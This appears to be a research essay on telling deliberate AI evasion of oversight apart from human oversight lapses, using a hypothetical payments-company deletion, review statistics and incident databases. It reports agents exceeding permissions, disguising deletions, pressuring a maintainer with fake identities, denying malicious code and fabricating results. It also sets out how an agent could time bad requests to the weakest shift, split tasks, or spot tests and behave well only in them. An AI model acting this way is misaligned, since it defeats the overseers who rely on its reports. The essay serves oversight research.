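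The most important objection for evasion and lapses is that some schemes force a choice between "human" and "AI" when the two interact. Slattery and colleagues concede that their taxonomy simplifies such cases. Their "other" value can include these interactions, but it also covers descriptions too vague to code. On the AI Incident Database page that applies this taxonomy to real incidents, the definition of "other" doesn't mention interaction. Only 8 incidents have that value, while 958 have the value "post-deployment". *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from news reports, drops "other", so every incident must be classified as caused by either a human or an AI system, and as either intentional or unintentional.

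This is a fault in particular schemes, not in attribute coding itself. *RiskNet* already lets coders give an incident more than one domain, so it could do the same for causes. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), coders could assign several of 12 failure modes to one incident, and they still agreed well with each other. A database could also replace the question of who caused an incident with two others: whether the AI system worked against the check, and whether the check failed for reasons the system didn't cause. If the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unknown", each question satisfies the rule of exactly one characteristic, and an incident can be recorded as an evasion, a lapse, both or neither.

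More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. Slattery and colleagues had one person code each risk, with discussion where necessary, and report no formal test of whether people outside their team would choose the same codes. If two coders agreed 90% of the time on each of three fields, and their disagreements were independent, they would agree on all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). With seven fields, it would be about 48%.

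But a disagreement does less damage when it affects one field among several rather than the only label. Two investigators at the payments company might never agree on whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, but they could still both record that the description was false and that the screen didn't show the script.

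## Whether the same safeguards work against both

Two investigators who disagree about whether the agent meant to mislead anyone may still agree on what the payments company should change. The choice of category matters little to the company if one change would have stopped both deletions. But if each deletion needs its own change, a manager who sees only a combined total could spend the whole budget on the wrong one. Lumpers expect shared fixes to be common, while splitters expect to need separate ones often, so their positions start to lead to different decisions here.

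### Average review and the weakest shift

A bad request can reach the reviewers at a random moment or at a moment the agent has picked. Suppose review takes place in several situations, such as different shifts. Let wᵢ be the share of requests that arrive in situation i, and mᵢ the fraction of bad requests that reviewers miss there. Bad requests that arrive at random get through at the average rate:

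average miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ

An agent that can tell where review is weakest, and can wait for it, gets its bad requests through at the highest mᵢ instead.

Suppose the company's day and night shifts handle equal numbers of requests, and reviewers miss 10% of the bad ones by day and 40% by night. Bad requests that arrive at random get through 25% of the time, but an agent that saves them all for the night gets 40% of them through. Even if it saves only half for the night and submits the rest at random, 32.5% get through.

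The company could add a second, independent reviewer to both shifts, improve the day shift until it misses only 1% of bad requests, or improve the night shift until it is as good as the day shift. The table gives the share of bad requests that would get through in each case.

| | Random timing | Night shift half the time, otherwise random | Always the night shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 25% | 32.5% | 40% |
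| Second independent reviewer | 8.5% | 12.25% | 16% |
| Day shift misses 1% | 20.5% | 30.25% | 40% |
| Night shift misses 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Improving the day shift lowers the average from 25% to 20.5% but does nothing to stop an agent that waits for the night. A good average can therefore mislead people about evasion. Repairing the weakest point helps against both kinds of failure.

In this example, even a company that worries only about lapses should fix the night shift first, because it has more room to improve. But if only 5% of requests arrived at night, the average miss rate would start at 11.5%. Improving the day shift would cut it to about 3%, while improving the night shift would cut it only to 10%. A company worried about lapses should then start with the day shift, but one worried about evasion should still start with the night shift, because daytime improvements don't affect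 an agent that waits for night. Splitters therefore have a better case when the weakest situation is also rare.

The figures for a second reviewer depend heavily on the two reviewers making errors independently. Two people who read the same false description will probably make the same mistake, so a second reader of the disguised deletion might have added nothing. The benefit is uncertain even when nobody is hiding anything. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that having two people search for rare targets reduced misses in one earlier study but not in another.

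The calculation also assumes the agent can choose only when to act. An agent that can make a request harder to judge can raise the miss rate, so 40% isn't an upper limit.

### Measures that mainly prevent lapses

Staffing rules and workload limits are meant to help a reviewer who has 400 approvals to get through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation", in which agents work faster than people can check and reviewers can become less careful long before anything visibly fails.

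*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this fading among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the early period of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late period. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general.

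The agents' code may have improved, which would make more approvals and fewer comments reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality, but they still recommend rotating reviewers and re-checking long runs of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the task without AI, and that nobody review output they stand to benefit from. These measures might well have prevented the deletion made in plain view, but none would have corrected the false description in the other case.

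Reliance drills test whether people are still paying attention. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposed them, modelled on the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. An investigator plants a deliberate mistake in an AI system's output, one that the user would have avoided when working alone, and sees whether the user catches it. Afterwards, the investigator checks that the mistake did no harm, explains the drill to the user and offers training if necessary. The payments company could put a request to delete audit records in the queue, as long as approving it didn't delete anything.

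Hunter and colleagues warn that drills can make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. They also think some settings, such as nuclear command, are too dangerous for drills during live work.

Interface design is harder to classify. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents causing trouble with users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The reviewer of the disguised deletion also could not see the effect of what they were approving, but an approval screen can hide a deletion even when the agent has not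 disguised it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a better screen helps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent instead follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note, builds a file from the raw invoices, and asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the last step looks harmless on its own.

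Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- With a short description of the action, volunteers approved 55.0% of the bad requests.
- With the exact details of the action as well, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps added, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts arranged around a statement of what the action would do, they approved 24.2%.

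Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts at all. The advantage of the last screen over the plain log is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval that runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer bad approvals to 3.8 points more. Volunteers who used the last screen also approved slightly fewer good requests than those who saw only the short description, and took about twice as long, at a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, 400 approvals would take a little under four hours. But no volunteer made more than 12 decisions after two practice ones, so the study can't show whether people would still read the screen carefully by the 300th decision.

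A better screen helps against evasion only if the agent doesn't write its contents. If it does, a clearer layout only makes a false description easier to read. Hossain and colleagues filled their screen from a separate program's record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's own account. The layout therefore helps mainly against lapses, while the separate record helps against both lapses and evasion.

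### Measures that mainly prevent evasion

Developers try to prevent evasion with alignment training, which rewards a model for behaving as people intend. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. For example, models differed widely in how much they cheated in Gray Swan's tests. Alignment training also helps a little against lapses in oversight, because tired reviewers miss fewer bad requests when an agent submits fewer of them.

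Training, though, can make unwanted actions less likely without making them impossible. Stix and colleagues describe a 2025 case involving Operator, an agent that OpenAI had trained to ask for consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. A user told it only to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking. That may have been a mistake rather than evasion, but either way, Operator couldn't have bought the item if it had lacked permission to spend money. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) acknowledges that developers still can't guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

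Researchers can also look inside the model by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in its internal activity that tend to accompany false statements. A reliable probe might flag "clear temporary cache files" before a reviewer read it. It would have nothing to flag in the plain-view deletion, because that description was true. A company that only rents access to a model usually can't inspect its internals, so it would depend on the developer to run the probe.

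### Measures that work against both

Those who favor a single category can point to measures that work against both deliberate evasion and ordinary failures. Limited permissions are the obvious example, although Stix and colleagues point out that they make an agent less useful. They also leave gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than its task called for.

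Making actions reversible also helps in both cases. If the company moved deleted files into a holding area for 30 days, it could recover the audit records after either deletion. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would also help a busy reviewer decide which requests need the most attention.

Reversibility works only if somebody notices the loss in time, and a false description can delay that. Anyone who looked through the approvals would find the words "delete audit records" for the plain-view deletion, but only a routine clean-up for the disguised one. In the disguised case, the 30 days might run out before anyone needed the records. The company would also have to prevent the agent from emptying the holding area. Even then, some actions can't be undone. For example, nobody can recall a file once the auditor has read it.

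Logs that the agent can't alter help with both problems, because they let people compare what it did with what it reported. Hossain and colleagues tested the program behind their approval screen without human reviewers. It tracked which files the agent had built from which sources, and detected 89.2% of 120 points at which an agent was about to break a restriction. They also had the program block any action it classified as a violation or couldn't verify. For one agent, this reduced the rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, with only a small loss of legitimate work.

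These results come from attacks in which an outsider steers the agent through the material it reads, not from agents with goals of their own. Hossain and colleagues also assumed the outsider couldn't tamper with the recorder or the gate. The benefit would carry over to an evasive agent only if the agent couldn't tamper with them either. A log the agent can edit is still useful for investigating honest mistakes, but it is poor evidence against an evasive agent.

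AISI relied mostly on measures of this kind after an incident it reported in August 2026, in which AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened the agents' internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. Restricting and monitoring the agents' internet access makes sense whether they had misunderstood their limits or ignored them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise lists both mistakes and unsanctioned strategies among what good monitoring can detect.

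### When one measure undermines another

Some measures against evasion make lapses more likely. If a company distrusts its agent, it may require approval for every action, and soon nobody reads the requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. Sending this reviewer more actions improved safety at first, but past some point more dangerous actions got through. That result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan didn't test it on real people. If it holds in practice, an evasive agent could exploit it by submitting many harmless requests before a harmful one.

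Sending people fewer requests, the usual remedy for overload, can make evasion easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. This would help the reviewer with 400 approvals, but an evasive agent could break a forbidden task into steps that each look minor, as the invoice example illustrates. If the agent also rates the impact of its own actions, it can keep them out of the review queue altogether.

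Summaries carry a similar risk. They save time, but if the agent writes them, the reviewer sees less of what it did. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired. This would suggest that the agent is adapting to weaker oversight, or encouraging it.

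Refusing a request can also have side effects. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are built to look for another way when a user denies them permission. This is often helpful, such as when an agent can finish its task without the sensitive file it asked for. But if a reviewer refuses a deletion because the records matter, an agent that treats the refusal as an obstacle may try a route that doesn't require approval, so the reviewer may need to explain the refusal to the agent.

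If better training against evasion made bad requests less common, reviewers would probably miss a larger share of those that remained, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Such training still looks worthwhile. At the miss rates from Wolfe's experiment, cutting bad requests from 50 to 1 in every hundred would reduce the number that get through from 3.5 to 0.3. However, the remaining ones might be the best disguised.

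Safeguards in other fields can conflict in the same way, as when a locked cockpit door keeps out both hijackers and crew.

### What planted tests can measure

Planting test cases is one way to keep people from missing rare targets. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. In some blocks, they added 50 extra displays, either scattered among the others or grouped together, and gave students feedback on each. Students then found more Ts in the ordinary displays, without raising more false alarms.

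A further experiment suggested that the extra cases helped mainly by making targets seem more common. They mostly improved detection of targets that resembled the planted ones. Reading approval requests is very different from searching for letters, but a company that planted only requests openly labelled "delete audit records" might still train its reviewers to catch only those.

Planted requests can also measure how often reviewers fail, because the company knows which requests are bad and can count the misses on each shift. If reviewers actually missed 10% of bad requests by day and 40% by night, 100 planted requests per shift would estimate those rates to within about 6 and 10 percentage points respectively, which is enough to tell that the night shift is worse.

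The company has to measure its miss rate separately for each condition an evasive agent could exploit, such as the time of night. Suppose night reviewers miss 20% of bad requests in the first half of the shift and 60% in the second. If bad requests are spread evenly across the shift, the overall miss rate is 40%, but an agent that waits for the second half gets 60% of its bad requests through.

Airports have long used a similar system for baggage screeners. The X-ray machine projects a stored image of a weapon into a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Screeners who miss too many must take more training. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images and estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a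 gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the fakes will score well without necessarily being good at finding real weapons.

People can recognise tests, but an organisation can make the tests more realistic. It also helps if staff know that tests are possible, because a reviewer who thinks any request might be a test has a reason to read every request.

The same approach can mislead when the company tests the agent by giving it a chance to evade its supervisors. If the agent can tell tests from real work, it can behave well in the tests and save its bad requests for the real work. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to distinguish the two.

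Suppose an agent would evade its supervisors in a fraction d of real opportunities, recognises a fraction r of tests, and always behaves well in those it recognises. The tests will then find evasion at this rate:

measured rate = (1 − r) × d

If the agent would evade in 10% of real opportunities but recognises 90% of tests and doesn't evade in those, the measured rate is 1%. Running ten times as many tests would make that figure more precise but no closer to 10%. The company can't correct for the error unless it knows what share of tests the agent recognises, and it can't learn that just by asking the agent, which may be hiding what it knows.

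Evasion in a test is worth taking seriously if nobody instructed the agent to evade. A test that finds no evasion is much weaker evidence. By contrast, a reviewer who catches 95 of 100 realistic planted requests has shown skill at catching requests of that kind.

Test results for automated monitors, which are AI models that check an agent's actions, depend just as much on the choice of cases. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A company that knew only the lower figure might decide it no longer needed human reviewers at night.

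## Whether incident records can tell the two apart

A regulator choosing between stricter rules for human review and stricter tests of AI models would want to know which kind of failure does more harm. The regulator could consult incident databases, but most entries come from people who saw only part of what happened, and coders must infer the cause from these accounts. If coders can't reliably tell deliberate evasion from an oversight lapse, separate categories are of little use in a database, even if the difference is real.

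### Six ways that AI causes harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for recurring patterns in more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. She found six "mechanisms", three intentional and three unintentional.

| Mechanism | What happens | Who intends harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | The developer, and usually the user |
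| Misuse | Someone turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose | The user |
| Attack | Someone manipulates or disables a system | The attacker |
| AI failure | A system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | Nobody |
| Failure of human oversight | People working with a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes | Nobody |
| Integration harm | A system works as intended but does harm in its setting | Nobody |

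Those 200 or so incidents weren't a random sample, so Hoffmann then used the mechanisms to classify 200 others drawn at random from the database. AI failures contributed to 89, far more than any other mechanism did. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders usually can't find out which model somebody used.

The main example of an oversight failure comes from an English test for immigrants to the UK. ETS, which ran the test, used voice recognition software to catch people who had sat it for someone else. When the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings. A detector that flags almost everyone is plainly not working, but the staff still declared more than half of those tests invalid and all the others questionable. The government cancelled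 thousands of visas and began deporting people.

Hoffmann thinks the staff probably suffered from automation bias and from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first estimate one sees. Each decision may have looked reasonable on its own, and nobody seems to have checked the totals. The software did nothing to cause this, so the incident is a clear oversight lapse.

It is also a clear AI failure, since the software was wrong about many people. Conversely, some cases that Hoffmann presents as AI failures also involved human decisions. Faulty facial recognition led to at least eleven wrongful arrests, but police officers presumably decided to make each one. American courts used a risk score, and a judge admitted that it had led to a harsher sentence. In all of these cases, software made a mistake and a person acted on it. A coder can record both mechanisms for one incident, but a coder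 who picks only the more obvious one could easily put similar incidents under different headings. Hoffmann doesn't report whether a second coder would have made the same choices.

This scheme has no separate category for deliberate evasion by an AI system, because "intentional" refers only to what people intend. Nobody at the payments company or the agent's developer wanted the audit records deleted, so the disguised deletion would count as unintentional. It would probably be classed as an AI failure, like a crash or a biased score. The 89 AI failures could therefore include some evasions, but the total doesn't show how many. Recording human intent suits Hoffmann's purpose, which is to work out whose behaviour a policy should try to change. MIT's coding of the AI Incident Database can at least record an AI system as acting intentionally.

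### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for evasion directly. They expected news reports to miss most of it, since a journalist is unlikely to write about an agent that deletes a programmer's files. So they searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts in which users shared their conversations with AI systems between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026.

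| Stage | What the researchers did | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Collected posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screen | Had a cheap language model remove posts that were clearly irrelevant, keeping any doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, score each post from 0 to 9, and kept those with at least 5 | 895 posts |
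| Removing duplicates | Merged posts about the same event | 698 incidents |

The last stage matters because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event, in which an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

The score is meant to measure the strength of the evidence, but it also depends on how serious and strategic the behaviour was. A post with no transcript should get 0. A post should get 4 if the behaviour is unusual but an innocent explanation remains plausible, and 5 if an explanation related to scheming is more plausible. Under its instructions, the model should choose the lower score when uncertain and treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. Even so, 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

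These 698 incidents also include some that fall short of scheming. Scheming requires an AI system to both act against somebody's intentions and conceal something, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues call an incident "scheming-related" if the system did either.

Some of the incidents look like deliberate evasion. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running in a mode meant to be read-only, noted the restriction in its written reasoning, then gave itself more permissions and wrote a file anyway. An agent using Google's Gemini was supposed only to make plans but reportedly started a second agent that had permission to change code. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an agent's contribution, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The post was an attempt to pressure the person in control, but it was not covert.

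Other incidents look like mistakes. A user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked it to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive, including years of photographs. Nothing suggests it was trying to evade anyone. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the more severe harms they found could be better explained by poor understanding of instructions than by a hidden goal.

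The scoring model also rates misalignment and covertness separately for each post, so someone could use the underlying records, rather than the headline total, to count only the incidents that scored high on both. But the model doesn't record whether the user had a chance to stop the agent or approved what it did. If the payments company's reviewer had posted a screenshot after the plain-view deletion, the records couldn't show that the reviewer had clicked through an accurate warning unless the reviewer said so in the post. The scoring model might exclude the post as a mundane error, or it might count it as a case of a misaligned agent, which would add an oversight lapse to the total for scheming-related incidents.

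CSET's scheme thus has a category for oversight lapses but none for evasion, and the search of X, which can find evasion, has no field for lapses. Adding the two sets of figures wouldn't solve this, because they are counts of different things from different sources.

### How well the coders agreed

To test the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70 on a version of Cohen's kappa that treats large disagreements as worse than small ones:

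weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the coders' scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

By convention, 0.70 is "substantial" agreement. But this measure gives little weight to disagreements between a 4 and a 5, and that difference decides whether a post counts as an incident.

Suppose two coders score 50 posts, and a score of 5 or more counts as an incident. Both give 0 to the same 25 posts, and the first coder gives 4 to each of the other 25 while the second gives 5. The average squared difference is 0.5, against 10.5 expected by chance, so their weighted kappa is about 0.95, even though the first coder has found no incidents and the second has found 25. The experts who scored the posts from X may have agreed far more closely on the cut-off, but a kappa of 0.70 can't show that they did.

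The researchers had also chosen the 52 posts to include both clear examples and posts they thought showed nothing of interest. Coders tend to agree more on a set like that than on borderline cases, and most of the incidents in the final count were borderline.

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't quite show that it is better than a human coder, because the consensus for most posts was the average of two people's scores, which evens out individual quirks and is easier to match. The researchers also picked Opus from nine models because it did best on these same posts, so it might do a little worse on new ones. The experts and the model could also agree on a wrong answer if they all tend to see a strategy in the same kind of clumsy deletion.

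Coders can struggle even with questions that don't involve an AI system's goals. In the pilot study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, two reviewers coded ten incidents. Their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU AI Act and only 0.31 for the severity of the harm. On causes, including intent, all eight language models in the study agreed with the reviewers' consensus more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is encouraging for attribute coding, but only two of the ten incidents came from the risk domain that includes AI systems pursuing their own goals, and intent is much easier to code when a person has used a deepfake to commit fraud.

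### What the 4.9-fold rise measures

In their best-known result, Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The increase is far too large to be chance, but it is an increase in qualifying posts, which could have several causes.

The number of posts that scored at least 5 and described a new incident grew about 4.9-fold, partly because there were more posts overall. The number that passed the first screen grew 1.7-fold, and the share of those that met both criteria grew about 2.9-fold, from 0.21% to 0.61%.

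The cut-off was the same throughout, so it can't have produced the rise in that share on its own. But it can magnify a small change in scores, because so few posts reach it. If the scores of the screened posts followed a bell curve, the average would have to rise by only a little over a third of a standard deviation for the share above the cut-off to go from 0.21% to 0.61%. Worse behaviour by AI systems could cause a shift of that size, but so could users learning to post longer and clearer screenshots. Measuring the rise again using only the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more would be a useful check.

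The rise in "scheming-related" incidents could also come from ordinary mistakes, which the label can include. Several popular coding agents came out during these five months, and an agent that can delete files will sometimes delete the wrong ones. More mistaken deletions would raise the count just as more deception would. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate a greater tendency to scheme from wider use of agents or from changes in what people report. To do so, they would need to know in how many interactions an AI system could have schemed but didn't.

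The same centre now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which has continued the count with AISI funding. In August 2026 it announced its July figures. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes this as nearly double the June figure. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 306 in July, 158 in June and 1,664 in 2026 so far.

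Those figures are less alarming than the headlines of a "4.9-fold rise" in March and "nearly doubled" in August. July had about 9.9 incidents a day, compared with 10.0 in the last month of the original study, from 9 February to 12 March. If the Observatory's methods haven't changed since the study, the rate was about the same in both periods, even though people had presumably started using many more agents by July. July could still be a record for a calendar month, because the study's last month ran across two. If the total of 1,664 covers January to July, January to May averaged 240 incidents a month, and July was about 28% above that average. July was almost double June mainly because June was unusually low.

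### Reading intent into ambiguous behaviour

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique of scheming research by Summerfield and colleagues, takes its title from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In the most famous anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some researchers thought she had invented a name for the swan, but she might just have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of Nim's signing imitated what the teachers had just signed.

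According to the critique, researchers in both fields are too quick to see human traits in what they study, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory to test. An alarming screenshot, like the story of the swan, records something that really happened but leaves out all the occasions when nothing interesting happened.

The comparison with Nim may be even closer. In many of the incidents from X, the evidence includes a confession by the AI system. One coding agent made up data to suggest that it had fixed a fault, and said it did so "so you'd stop being angry". Another system said it had invented the results of trading tests "to sound authoritative". But chatbots tend to agree with their users, and a user who demands to know why an agent lied has already suggested the answer, so these confessions are weak evidence of the systems' reasons. The made-up data is still good evidence that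 something went wrong.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues have good replies to part of this criticism, the complaint that scheming appears only in artificial experiments. Their incidents happened in ordinary use, where the AI systems weren't responding to an actual test or to a scenario a researcher had designed to provoke them. Ordinary use is also better evidence of what systems tend to do than an experiment that instructs them to misbehave.

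They do less to answer the complaint about reading intent into incidents. Assuming mundane error when in doubt helps, as does the researchers' advice to trust what a system did over what it wrote in its reasoning. But someone still has to judge from a screenshot which explanation is more plausible, and can't rerun the task to see whether the behaviour changes when the user isn't watching. The researchers also expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation as models improve. That seems right for simple tasks, but more capable agents also get longer and vaguer assignments, which leave more room for honest misunderstanding.

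A rival explanation leaves out intent. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, argues that failure is a normal part of how agents work, because an agent has to turn a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and can go wrong at either step. It calls this the "goal-plan-execution gap". The gap would explain the deleted D: drive very well. It is a less convincing explanation for the agent that noted it was in read-only mode and then gave itself permission to write, since that agent had evidently understood the restriction.

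Ahmed (2026) asked in a press article, *'Going rogue'*, whether people should stop talking about faulty models as if they were human. Incident coders could drop words such as "lied" and "rogue" and still record that an agent got round a restriction it had noted.

### Incidents that nobody records

Even perfect coders can work only with the incidents that reach them. Suppose that in some period there are E evasions and L lapses, and that each evasion has a probability p of getting into a database, while each lapse has a probability q. Then, on average:

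recorded evasions / recorded lapses = (E × p) / (L × q)

If there were 10 evasions and 1,000 lapses, and the database recorded a fifth of the evasions but only one in a thousand of the lapses, it would contain two evasions and one lapse. Anyone who relied on it would conclude that evasion was twice as common, when lapses were a hundred times as common. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of each kind is actually recorded.

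Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports, over-represents incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. News stories can also leave out details needed to classify an incident. Daniel Atherton, who writes the database's regular summaries, told TIME that reports about scams on Facebook or Instagram implicate Meta but don't identify "what tools were used to create the scam".

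News coverage also affects what counts as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that collects news stories about AI. The monitor put the nearly 700 cases from the study of posts on X into one entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), and later gave the more than 300 incidents from July a single entry too. It automatically labels most articles in the first entry as reports of an "incident", meaning that harm has happened, but labels one article about the same study as a "hazard", meaning that harm might happen.

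The totals in different databases are therefore hard to compare. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), while the Loss of Control Observatory counted 464 in June and July alone. The difference doesn't show which source is more accurate, because the two track different things and many of the Observatory's cases did little or no harm.

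User posts overrepresent agents that surprise people. The Observatory counts a case only if somebody notices it and posts about it on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers wrote most of the posts. Confidentiality rules prevent many professionals from sharing what happens at work. People harmed by a system they never used have no conversation to share either, and they may be a large group. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who hadn't interacted with the system.

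Oversight lapses are poorly recorded in both kinds of source. A reviewer who approves 400 harmless requests unread has nothing to tell a journalist and no reason to tell anyone else. If one of the requests turns out to be harmful, the reviewer has a good reason to blame the agent. The English test became known because thousands of people lost their visas. Slow lapses may never become incidents. Hoffmann points out that harms such as over-reliance on AI in education rarely happen as separate events, so an incident database can't easily include them. The payments company's years of unread approvals would be hard to record for the same reason.

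Successful evasion is also missing from the records, because a user can post about a deception only after seeing through it. The better an agent is at hiding what it does, the less likely it is to appear. Companies can miss evasion in their own systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, other developers found similar incidents. According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), nobody had previously discovered or disclosed them. A chart of incidents by date of report would have shown a sudden rise that summer, although these incidents had happened before anyone recorded them.

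Incident records probably miss most lapses, and they miss the evasions that worked best, so it is hard to say even whether they overstate or understate how common evasions are relative to lapses. A fall in recorded evasions could mean that models had become better behaved or better at avoiding detection.

Better sources would help distinguish evasion from oversight failures more than better coders would. The Observatory wants AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents, as The News International reports, and Hoffmann wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. Aviation investigators can code "unsafe supervision" as a cause, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes, because the industry's formal reports contain much more about each accident than a news story does. Reports on AI agents could include what the approval screen displayed, what the agent actually ran, how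 long the reviewer looked at the request and how many others the reviewer handled that day. The payments company could get all four details from its logs, and they would distinguish its two deletions.

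## How to classify incidents that involve both

In a third version of the payments company's incident, the agent disguises the deletion and the reviewer approves it without reading it, so both labels apply. If most serious incidents are like this, few of them will fit into only one of two separate categories. Two of the best-documented incidents of summer 2026 involved both kinds of failure. They began as tests of how well AI agents can attack computer systems and ended with agents acting against real people or companies.

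### AISI's cyber tests

AISI wanted to measure the most that current models could do, so it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and gave the agents access to the open internet. It ran 122 tests with seven models, each time asking an agent to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), between 25 and 28 July agents in ten of those tests took 19 actions outside the test's limits. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and one using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

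In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the project, to approve the code. According to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. When another user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supportive review, timed to look independent. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

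AISI had made mistakes too. In some runs it had set up the prompt wrongly, so the agent treated the challenge as solvable only by going beyond its limits. But agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions, and the news site DHInsights reports that AISI can't confirm that the faulty prompts made the behaviour more common. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

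AISI is restricting internet access, monitoring tests live, and adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. DHInsights reports that AISI is also building a separate AI model to check actions before they run, and scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour.

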